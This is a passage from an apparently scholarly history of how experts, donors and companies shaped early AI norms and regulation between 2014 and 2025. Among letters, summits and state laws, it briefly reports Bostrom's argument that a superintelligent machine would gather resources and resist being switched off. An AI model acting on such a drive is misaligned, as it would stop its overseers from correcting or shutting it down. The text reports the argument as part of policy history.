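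European opposition to genetically modified crops fits this later view better than it fits the parable. Experts probably have the most influence before organised interests see a reason to take up the subject.

### Whose preferences policy follows

Public opinion may have little effect on policy, whoever forms it. To examine this, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular change in national policy. Gilens and Page checked whether each change happened within four years. For each question, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among people at the 90th income percentile (a household income of about $146,000 in 2012). They also recorded which of 43 major interest groups and industries supported or opposed the change.

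Gilens and Page found that the preferences of average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups were each related to government policy when analysed separately. When they put all three into one statistical model, the estimated influence of average citizens almost disappeared, with a coefficient of 0.03, compared with 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. The government adopted a change about 18% of the time when about one in five affluent people favoured it, and about 45% of the time when four in five did.

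Critics pointed out that the two income groups rarely disagreed. Their preferences had a correlation of about 0.78, which makes it hard to separate their influence with any model. Omar Bashir argued in 2015 that the method tended to understate the influence of people in the middle. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Wlezien then found that majorities of the two groups wanted different outcomes on only 185 of the same 1,779 proposals. The affluent got their way on roughly 98 of those (53%) and the middle on roughly 87 (47%). If each group had an equal chance of winning, a split at least that uneven would occur nearly half the time.

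Gilens and Page reasonably answered the point about agreement by arguing that average citizens are lucky, not influential, if they get what they want only when richer people want it too. Counting majorities is also crude, since it treats a 51% to 49% split like an 80% to 20% one. But the close result on the 185 disputed proposals is hard to reconcile with average citizens having no influence. The original claim was probably too strong, although the affluent and organised groups may well have an advantage that a count of majorities misses.

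The affluent in this study were also a poor stand-in for the elites who make early rules for a technology. A government scientist drafting laboratory safety guidelines may earn less than a dentist at the 90th percentile of income, who has no more say over those guidelines than anyone else. The data also cover only proposals that were already prominent enough for a pollster to ask about. The 1,779 proposals would therefore leave out any rule that specialists had settled, or idea they had quietly dropped, before that point.

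## The first norms for advanced AI, 2014–2022

Between 2014 and 2022, experts proposed scores of norms for artificial intelligence (AI), while most people had only a vague idea of what it was. Some worried that future machines might escape human control, and their subject became known as AI safety. Others, who usually called their subject AI ethics, worried about how companies, police forces and armies were already using AI. Safety and ethics researchers signed some of the same letters but often thought each other's concerns were a distraction.

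### From a book to an open letter

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people might be unable to control a machine far more intelligent than themselves. He thought such a machine could have almost any goal, and that almost any goal would give it reasons to gather resources and stop people from switching it off. For example, a machine built only to make paper clips would keep making them after people had enough. Bostrom wanted researchers to solve this problem before anyone could build such a machine. He also proposed that people develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in line with widely shared ethical ideals.

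Nobody could test Nick Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* because no such system existed, so its influence depended on who took it seriously. Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially "more dangerous than nukes".

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new charity in Boston, invited AI researchers, executives, economists and lawyers to a meeting in Puerto Rico. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the founders of the AI company DeepMind helped plan the meeting, and the speakers included Bostrom and Musk. The organisers admitted no reporters, unlike those of Asilomar in 1975, and barred anyone from sharing a speaker's remarks without permission.

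The institute then published an open letter asking researchers to make AI safe and beneficial as well as more capable. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), reports more than 70 early signatories, including DeepMind's three founders. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) counts more than 8,000 in all. Signing required little of researchers because, unlike the biologists' letter of 1974, this one did not ask anyone to stop an experiment. Many researchers took up the work, partly because a few donors paid for it.

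### The donors

*New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) attributes Musk's $10 million gift to the widespread agreement he saw among the letter's signatories. But Musk had spoken at the conference and signed the letter himself, so he was hardly an outsider persuaded by the experts.

Nearly 300 teams applied for grants, and the institute chose 37 to share about $7 million. One grant went to research institutes at Oxford and Cambridge, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015). Bostrom directed the Oxford institute, and the Cambridge institute, CSER, had supported the Puerto Rico conference.

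Some of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a funder backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its staff explained in *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) that they mainly wanted to help a new field grow. One of their advisers, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, sat on the review panel. He argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round. Ten did, and four of those received grants. The staff had also become more worried that some applicants would describe work they had already planned as safety research.

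Private funding may also have influenced public funding. An official at the National Science Foundation, a US government funder, contacted the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell partly because of the open letter. Russell then pressed for one of the foundation's calls for proposals to include wording similar to the institute's.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted $30 million to OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory that Musk, Sam Altman and others had founded in 2015. According to Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, the grant came with a seat on OpenAI's board for Open Philanthropy's director, Holden Karnofsky. He and another board member would oversee the laboratory's work on safety and governance. The grant thus gave the funder a say in how OpenAI was run, before it became one of the most important companies in the industry.

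In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, Pueyo (2018) objected that Bostrom and like-minded writers treated a political problem as a technical one, asking how to make a machine share its programmer's goals while taking for granted the economy in which companies would build it. Pueyo argued that machines perfectly aligned with competitive markets could still harm most people. His complaint resembles Krimsky's about recombinant DNA and is partly fair. The grants did include six projects on policy and strategy, but donors and researchers chose those questions too.

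### Twenty-three principles

In January 2017 the institute held another conference, this time at Asilomar, to agree on a list of norms. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) explains the procedure. The organisers collected opinions from published reports, merged those that overlapped and asked participants for changes before the meeting. At Asilomar, small groups revised the list and sometimes wrote competing versions of a principle. The organisers then surveyed all the participants on every version and kept 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of them.

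At a meeting of 100 people, 11 could therefore have blocked any principle. The threshold favoured statements that hardly anyone would oppose, such as that AI systems should be safe and secure. But people who supported a principle did not always agree about what mattered. One principle stated that, without a consensus, researchers should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI. Dan Weld, a computer scientist who signed the list, said this principle bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He was much more worried about job losses and about terrorists using AI.

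Belfield writes that several thousand AI researchers signed the principles. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) gives an early count of 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 other people, so about two-thirds came from outside the field. The last principle closely followed Bostrom's proposal about superintelligence and the common good, made less than three years earlier. By signing, some of the people trying to build the technology publicly committed to that norm.

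Keeping the commitment was harder than making it. One principle was that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, but it didn't specify who would check. Another was to avoid an arms race in autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human direction. In September 2026, ministers and UN officials were still urging governments to start negotiating a binding treaty on such weapons, according to the Future of Life Institute.

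### OpenAI's promises

In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter with a much more demanding norm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

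The promise was unusual because a company was offering to give up a race it might otherwise win. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival shared its values and how likely the rival was to succeed. It is not publicly known to have stepped aside for anyone, though it may never have thought the conditions applied. In April 2026 Altman published a new set of principles without this pledge (Euronews, 2026). *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company had also dropped the word "safely" from that statement.

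In February 2019 OpenAI tried out a norm of limiting the release of models that could be misused. It announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a piece of text in fluent English, but released only a small version because it feared people would use the full one to produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full one in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Critics thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to attract publicity and making it harder for outside researchers to check its claims. The delay offered limited protection, since two computer science graduates published their own copy of the full model in August.

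Developers kept part of this norm. In 2020 OpenAI let customers use GPT-3, a more powerful successor to GPT-2, only through its own servers, and Google kept its strongest language models private. But restricting access also let OpenAI charge for it, so the restrictions are weak evidence that developers were following a norm. Companies that expected to gain from openness released their models more freely. In August 2022, for example, Stability AI let anyone download its image generator, Stable Diffusion.

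### Bias, surveillance and work

Ethics researchers could measure harms in products that people were already using. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. They used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

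An overall accuracy figure can hide this gap. If 90 of 100 test photographs showed lighter-skinned men and ten showed darker-skinned women, a program with those error rates would make about four mistakes and score about 96%. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore wanted companies to test their products on each group separately and report the results.

In a 2019 follow-up, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that all three companies had sharply reduced their errors on darker-skinned women. Amazon, which the original study had not tested, misclassified about 31% of them. This comparison suggests that publicity made a difference, because general progress in the technology should have helped Amazon too.

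Campaigners cited such results when they asked cities to ban facial recognition, although guessing a person's sex is a different task from matching a face to a name. In May 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its police and other agencies from using the technology. Oakland, Boston and Portland, Oregon, soon did the same. The campaigners were ahead of national opinion, since 56% of Americans in a 2019 Pew Research Center survey trusted the police to use facial recognition responsibly. The bans have a mixed record. New Orleans relaxed its ban in 2022, two years after passing it, and the *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them.

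Employees also influenced how companies used AI. In March 2018, Google's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the US Department of Defense, became public. Belfield reports that 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest in April. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that included a promise not to develop AI for weapons. It removed that promise in February 2025. The employees changed Google's conduct for several years, but the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors.

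Campaigners had less success with AI's effect on work. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, and Osborne spoke in Puerto Rico. Governments preferred training as the remedy. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) studied 63 documents on AI from 2016 to 2020 that the US federal government had selected as important. Calls to improve workers' skills appeared throughout them, but very few documents proposed a stronger safety net or redistributive taxes.

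### Eighty-four guidelines and one agreement between governments

By 2019 companies, professional bodies and governments were publishing principles for AI. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, counted 84 sets, most of them from after 2016. Transparency appeared in 73 and fairness or justice in 68, but no principle appeared in all 84. The publishers also disagreed about what these principles meant and how to put them into practice. A company could satisfy one idea of transparency by telling people it used AI, but another only by letting outsiders inspect the program. No African or South American country had produced its own guidelines, although a few had taken part through international bodies.

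The principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, had more official weight. In May 2019 its 36 members and six other countries adopted them on the advice of an expert group. They agreed that AI should respect human rights and democratic values, and that its developers and operators should be accountable. The agreement was not binding and set no penalties, so it is hard to say whether a government has broken it. Its clearest effect may have been on vocabulary, because the European Union later based its legal definition of an AI system on the OECD's.

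The European Commission also appointed 52 experts to write ethics guidelines. Belfield noted that Commissioner Margrethe Vestager had strongly indicated that future regulation would draw on their work. The Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021. This is the period's clearest case of experts' voluntary principles preparing the way for binding law.

### Belfield's epistemic community

Belfield tried to explain why AI researchers and campaigners had achieved so much. He treated them as an epistemic community and applied five conditions, taken from Cross's literature review, that make experts more persuasive. Experts have more influence when an issue is uncertain and salient, when they have access to decision-makers and understand them, and when they act early or while officials still regard the matter as technical. It also helps if they are credible and more united than their opponents.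 The fifth condition, "policy field coherence", means that respected figures are available, the issue involves technical systems, and the experts' aims fit the norms of existing institutions.

He thought all five conditions currently favoured the AI community, though more on some subjects than others. Researchers had figures on biased programs, for example, but none on casualties from autonomous weapons, which no army had yet used. He expected the experts' influence to shrink as the terms of debate became fixed and AI became tied to broader political beliefs.

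Belfield also thought that researchers could pressure their employers because companies found them hard to replace. In a small British survey he cites, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over a product they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. He warned that this power might decline as universities trained more specialists. Estimates of the number of specialists ranged from 22,400 to 300,000, so it was unclear how scarce they were.

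Belfield's account explains well why the experts got a hearing, but it makes them sound more united than they were. Haas's definition requires a shared policy aim, and researchers who wanted to prevent a machine takeover did not necessarily want the same rules as those who wanted to keep cameras off the streets. Belfield also worked at CSER, which was part of the movement he was assessing.

Researchers' bargaining power soon proved limited at Google, which had given up a contract to satisfy its staff but insisted on controlling what they published. In December 2020 Gebru, who by then co-led its AI ethics team, lost her job after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. Thousands of employees and academics signed a letter of protest, but she did not return.

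### What Americans thought in 2018

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018 and published the results in January 2019 as *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. They found that 41% supported developing AI and 22% opposed it, while the rest took neither side or did not know. They also found that 82% agreed that AI and robots needed careful management. Because that question didn't include a specific rule or any downsides, the 82% shows a general preference for caution rather than a demand for anything the experts were proposing.

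Many people did not know which products used AI. Most thought that driverless cars and virtual assistants used it, but not Google Search or Netflix's recommendations. Yet the median respondent saw a 54% chance that, by 2028, machines would be better than a typical person at almost all economically relevant tasks. About 12% expected such machines to have an extremely bad effect on humanity. That answer included the words "possibly human extinction", so some respondents may never have considered the idea before, and the result may not reflect existing support for Bostrom's warning.

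The public was also reluctant to leave AI to experts. University researchers and the US military were the most trusted to develop it, but only about half of respondents had at least a fair amount of confidence in them. Zhang and Dafoe interviewed each person once, so they could not tell how many would have given the same answers later.

Federal officials paid little attention to such surveys. Schiff found that only 13 of his 63 documents mentioned public opinion as a factor. Officials mentioned experts in 57 documents and the public in 46, but their detailed plans were mostly for involving experts. Innovation was the dominant theme in 40 documents and ethics in 12. Ethics researchers had got fairness and bias into 41 documents, but officials often listed them among many other problems without proposing a remedy.

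### Four laws in three states

Neither American party had a settled position on AI. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, note that Democrats in Zhang and Dafoe's survey were more supportive of AI development, but that party made no significant difference to whether people thought governing AI was important. To find out how politicians saw the subject, the researchers emailed all 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and received answers from 129 legislative offices in 44 states.

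Of the legislators who replied, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties, and 96% supported careful management. The parties disagreed more when the questions were more specific. Formal government regulation appealed to 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans, and 51% of Democrats but 18% of Republicans thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits. These percentages are rough because fewer than 2% of legislators replied, and only about 43 of those who did were Democrats.

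The histories of four laws show how legislators reached agreement. In 2019 Idaho considered a bill on programs that help judges decide whom to release before trial. Its Republican sponsor at first wanted proof that the programs were free of bias. After opponents disputed that racial bias was a problem, he settled for requiring the programs' workings to be public, and the bill passed unanimously. The head of the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail, had helped draft the bill. These companies lose business when courts release people without bail, so they had a commercial reason to make such programs harder to use. This fits Culpepper's account of quiet politics, except that organised business wanted more regulation here.

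Illinois passed a law in 2019 that required employers to tell job applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. It had support from both parties. In 2021 legislators proposed that employers who relied only on AI to choose whom to interview should also report applicants' race. That passed too, but a small group of Republicans voted against it, even though another Republican had argued for it in committee.

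Colorado went in the other direction. In 2021 it passed a law on unfair discrimination in insurance pricing by a party-line vote. Insurers and chambers of commerce opposed the bill, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. The next year some Republicans supported a stricter law that paused new purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools. Six academics spoke or wrote in favour. Only two witnesses opposed it, both from the security industry, and an association of police chiefs wanted a pause until there were clear rules.

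Jacobson and colleagues attribute early agreement to AI's novelty and to how sponsors used that novelty. Because AI was not yet associated with either party, sponsors could present it as a matter of privacy or openness rather than race or policing. The researchers use the term "subsystem shopping" for choosing the policy area where a proposal will face least resistance. Academics were useful because both parties would listen to them on specific questions. AI companies had not yet organised an effective lobby.

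The researchers also suspect that some of the agreement was a "pseudo-consensus". A Democrat could vote for a weak disclosure rule as a first step towards a stronger one, while a Republican could vote for it to prevent a stronger one. Illinois fits this interpretation because the disagreement appeared as soon as someone proposed the next step. But the researchers studied only bills that became law, so they may have missed cases where party conflict killed a bill early. Four laws are also too few to separate the influence of academics from the influence of the bills' subject matter. Colorado's insurers had a long history of fighting regulation, and six professors might not have changed any Republican votes on that bill.

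## From expert warnings to government policy on AI, 2023 to mid-2025

By early 2023, 100 million people a month were using ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI had released in November 2022, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy. Many more people now had some experience of AI, but trying a chatbot did not give them a view on how governments should regulate the company that made it. The people who proposed rules in 2023 were mostly the same kinds of experts, donors and executives who had written the principles of the previous decade, but now presidents and prime ministers wanted to meet them.

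### Two letters

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They cited the Asilomar principles of 2017 and OpenAI's statement that it might at some point be important to limit the growth of computing power for new models. The institute eventually counted 31,810 signatures.

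No leading developer announced a pause. In 1974 the biologists had promised to defer their own experiments, but most of the 2023 signatories were asking other people to stop. Roose (2023) pointed out in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that few of them worked at the leading laboratories. Elon Musk signed the letter the same month he registered a new AI company, xAI.

The signatories also listed longer-term measures, including new regulators, tracking of large computing resources, watermarks on AI-generated content and public funding for safety research. Versions of several of these measures became policy within a year. Kingdon would expect politicians to adopt some measures from such a list while ignoring the main demand. But other people had been proposing the same measures, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the letter caused the policies.

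On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed at first, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected researchers in the field. According to Roose, the organisers first showed the statement to a few well-known experts, and it then reached the laboratories, where some employees signed. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, kept it short because he thought a list of 30 proposals would dilute the message.

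That choice won signatures from people who disagreed about almost everything else. It also meant that the signatories agreed on a danger but not on a remedy, so they were not an epistemic community in Haas's sense. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) cited a recent poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. One question asked in a month of alarming headlines can't show whether those people would have given the same answer a year later or voted on the issue.

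Some observers suspected a marketing ploy, and the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) examined that possibility. Executives who say their product could end the world are also telling people how powerful it is. This motive fits the executives better than Hinton, who had just left Google so that he could speak freely, or the professors who had no product to sell.

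### Promises to the White House

In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists eight promises that the four companies, along with Amazon, Inflection and Meta, made on 21 July. These included testing models before release, partly with independent experts, protecting models from theft, developing watermarks, reporting what their systems could and could not do, and studying bias and other social harms. Harris did not meet consumer, labour and civil rights leaders until that July, two months after she met the executives.

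The promises covered only models more powerful than any already released, so a company could sign and have no obligations until someone built one. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signing company's own best.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 signatories on what each had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to run it. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on this commitment.

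A zero meant that the researchers had found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. Some signatories also hardly developed models. The scores therefore measure disclosure better than conduct. They also cannot show whether the promises changed anything, because a company might have tested its models anyway. Wang and colleagues point out that the White House had created no way to check.

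Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 legally required developers of models larger than any then in existence to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. Congress passed no law to back the order, so the next president could cancel it without congressional approval.

### Britain changes course

In March 2023 the British government published a white paper on AI, calling specific rules for models like ChatGPT "premature". It planned to rely on existing regulators and gave £100 million to a taskforce meant mainly to build British capabilities and encourage businesses to use AI. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. He announced one in June. He also shifted the taskforce's focus to safety and chose Ian Hogarth, an entrepreneur who had signed the pause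 letter, to run it.

Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, examines how ideas shape policy decisions and finds that Britain changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis and talk of a threat to all humanity. She regards the power to set the agenda on digital technology as a distinct kind of power that can reduce or worsen the technology's harms.

Her study covers one country, and this kind of analysis is better at explaining how ministers understood their choices than at establishing what they would have done without the warnings. Sunak had other reasons to act. He wanted an international role for Britain after it left the European Union, and he knew Silicon Valley well. A House of Lords committee had already proposed a summit in 2018, to be held by the end of 2019. The proposal went ahead only when there was a problem to attach it to and a politician willing to adopt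 it, much as Kingdon describes.

The British government committed money and staff within weeks, but it did not pass a law. In a speech shortly before the summit, Sunak said that companies should not be "marking their own homework", but also that Britain would not rush to regulate. The Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by mid-2025.

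The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Representatives of 28 countries, including the United States and China, and of the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and agreed to keep studying the risk, but did not agree to any limits. A smaller group discussed safety testing on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the European Union, ten of the countries (China is not among them) and companies including OpenAI, Meta and xAI.

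Britain turned its taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind, and the United States announced its own. These institutes gave governments staff who could test models themselves. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that the British institute moved as fast as a start-up. The British institute had no legal power to demand models, so it tested those that companies chose to provide.

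### From one company's policy to law

The norm that went furthest in these years was that developers should publish policies tying their safeguards to their models' dangerous abilities. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, dates the idea to its own work in 2023. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. Its safety levels were modelled on those that laboratories use for dangerous microbes, which resemble the NIH's containment levels for recombinant DNA. If tests showed that a model could, for example, substantially help someone make a biological weapon, the policy required Anthropic to put stricter safeguards in place before releasing it, and to pause if they were not ready.

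The same month, the British technology secretary asked leading companies to publish their safety policies in time for the Bletchley summit, and they did so on 27 October. That day the government also issued its own guidance, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which lists "responsible capability scaling" first among nine recommended practices. The term is almost the name of Anthropic's policy, and the idea had gone from one company to official guidance in about five weeks, without any vote.

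Experts disagreed about how good the companies' policies were. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge, compared them with the government's list and gave Anthropic 82% and Amazon 58%. Anthropic's high score may partly reflect the fact that the first item on the list resembled its own policy. *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, a post on an effective altruism forum, argued that none of the policies came close to adequate and that the government should have asked for independent risk assessments.

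In May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including the Chinese firm Zhipu AI, agreed to write such policies. They promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep it below them. By March 2025, METR counted twelve developers with published policies. This looks like the cascade that Finnemore and Sikkink describe, with companies in place of states. Firms had reason to sign because doing so demanded little of them and refusing would have drawn attention.

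The norm first became law in the European Union. The AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how they can comply, and its safety chapter calls for a framework much like Anthropic's. Companies may refuse to sign the code, as Meta did, but the Act still applies to them. California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

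A company still decides most of what its framework contains and can rewrite it, as several later did. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that let it relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones. The frameworks did sometimes burden companies. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons. But for most of this period the frameworks seldom stopped a company from doing what it wanted, just as the 14-day limit on embryo research seldom stopped scientists before 2016.

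### Who wrote about AI in Swedish newspapers

Britain and the United States are home to the companies and charities that issued the warnings, so they may be unusual. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, looked at Sweden, where political parties have traditionally led opinion. They searched a newspaper archive for opinion articles from 2000 to October 2023 that mentioned AI, found 318, and kept the 74 that were really about it. Three academics, from economics, computer science and political science, divided up the articles and recorded whether each one's central argument concerned a concrete and present risk, a hypothetical or existential risk, or no risk.

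Academics wrote 31 of the articles, people from companies 15, politicians 14, campaign groups and charities 10, and mixed teams from companies and universities the other four. Present risks were central to 31 articles and long-term risks to 11. No politician or computer scientist wrote about long-term risk. Warnings about it came mainly from mathematicians, philosophers and economists, and one mathematician wrote four of them. Most of the politicians' articles did not argue about risk at all.

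Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that an academic elite, not a political one, was leading the debate. Their evidence supports only the weaker claim that academics wrote more of the opinion articles (42%) than any other group, perhaps because editors prefer professors on technical subjects. The study did not measure whether readers or ministers took up the academics' concerns. The articles were also divided among the coders, so most had only one coder, and coders could easily disagree about whether a risk was present or hypothetical. One of the researchers had co-written two of the articles, though a colleague coded those.

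### The dispute over capture

In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy, which had funded the 2015 safety grants and OpenAI, was also paying for AI advisers in Washington. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that placed fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics thought the fellows would push legislators to focus on distant catastrophes and favour licensing rules that suited large developers. Some also saw a conflict of interest, because the funder and its leaders had personal and financial ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

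Horizon replied that it did not choose fellows for their views on AI or tell them what to advocate, and that the offices supervised their work. Congress has relied on outside fellows for decades because its own staff is small. In December 2023 *Politico* reported that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies were helping to fund a different group of AI fellows through a long-established scientific association.

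The replies rebut the accusation of secret instructions better than the accusation of influence. A funder can influence policy without telling advisers what to say, by paying to train people who already take its concerns seriously. Bachrach and Baratz would look for the proposals that never reached a senator, but nobody has published a count of them. The reporting established that the fellows had access, but not that any bill would have been different without them.

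In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that makers of the most powerful models should need a licence. Smaller firms and open-source developers suspected that he wanted to keep competitors out. Supporters of licensing replied that it would apply only to a handful of very expensive models. Both sides could be right, since a rule aimed at real dangers can still favour companies that can afford lawyers.

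Other critics objected to the focus on future AI. Timnit Gebru and three co-authors answered the pause letter within days, arguing that talk of future machine minds drew attention away from exploited workers, biased systems and the concentration of power in a few companies. The pause letter's first footnote had cited one of their papers as evidence of AI's risks. Cheung (2024), in *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest*, repeats a question from Meredith Whittaker, a former Google researcher, who asked why developers don't pause if they think the technology is so dangerous. Before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 civil society groups and individuals complained to Sunak that it had shut out the people AI was most likely to affect. In *Governance fix?*, Ulnicane examined the summit and early work by the G7 and the OECD, and found the approach narrow and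 technocratic.

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, extend the complaint to all sides. They compared a statement by a group that warns of extinction, a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants faster development, and the research philosophy of Gebru's institute. They argue that treating AI's path as inevitable, whether it leads to disaster or abundance, leaves little room for ordinary democratic choices. They think some critics of present harms are fatalistic too, although Gebru's institute insists that communities can refuse harmful systems. They read only one text from each camp, and these texts are not evidence of what any government did.

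Those accused of drawing attention away from present harms said that governments could deal with both these and long-term risks. Hendrycks called it crucial to address existing harms, and the pause letter had mentioned propaganda and lost jobs. The evidence partly supports them. The White House promises covered bias and privacy, and Biden's order covered discrimination and workers' rights. In Sweden, the number of articles about present risks grew faster after ChatGPT than the number about long-term risks. The critics have a better case on money and institutions. Britain spent £100 million on a body whose main task was to test the most advanced models, and the Bletchley governments mentioned fairness and privacy but made frontier risk the subject of their future work.

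### Reversals in California, Washington and Paris

In February 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a California bill that was the first serious attempt to turn the warnings into binding American law. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage. The state could have sued developers who did not comply.

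Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported the bill, and the Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did prominent investors and several Democratic members of Congress from California. Anthropic thought the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. This split counts against the view that donors and companies had captured the agenda together, because the donors' allies and most of the large companies were on opposite sides of the most important bill of the period. It fits Culpepper's account better, since companies that had accepted voluntary promises, and in some cases asked for regulation, fought a specific law with penalties.

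Polls did not reliably show what Californians thought of SB 1047, the state's AI safety bill. A poll for the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found 70% support, while one for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28%. Each sponsor described the bill in its own way, and answers that vary this much with the description reflect little settled opinion. The legislature passed the bill by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them, and that it might give the public a false sense of security.

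Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, but the companies' voluntary promises remained. Three weeks later, governments met in Paris for the AI Action Summit, whose French hosts had dropped the word "safety" from the title. Vice President J. D. Vance told them that he had come to talk about opportunity, and warned against excessive regulation. About 60 countries signed the final statement, including China, but the United States and Britain did not. Britain then renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, though both continued to test models.

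Voters had not demanded any of these reversals. AI was a minor subject in the 2024 presidential election, and Trump won on other issues. A small group of advisers who believed in safety rules had lost influence in Washington to another small group who did not, including Andreessen and the investor David Sacks. The order was easy to undo because it rested on presidential authority and had no large group of supporters who would punish Trump for revoking it.

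### The vote on state laws

In May 2025 Republicans on a House committee added a clause to Trump's budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Large AI companies and investors had complained about following 50 sets of rules. The clause took up a few paragraphs in a bill of about 1,000 pages, which the House passed by one vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known the clause was there and would have opposed it.

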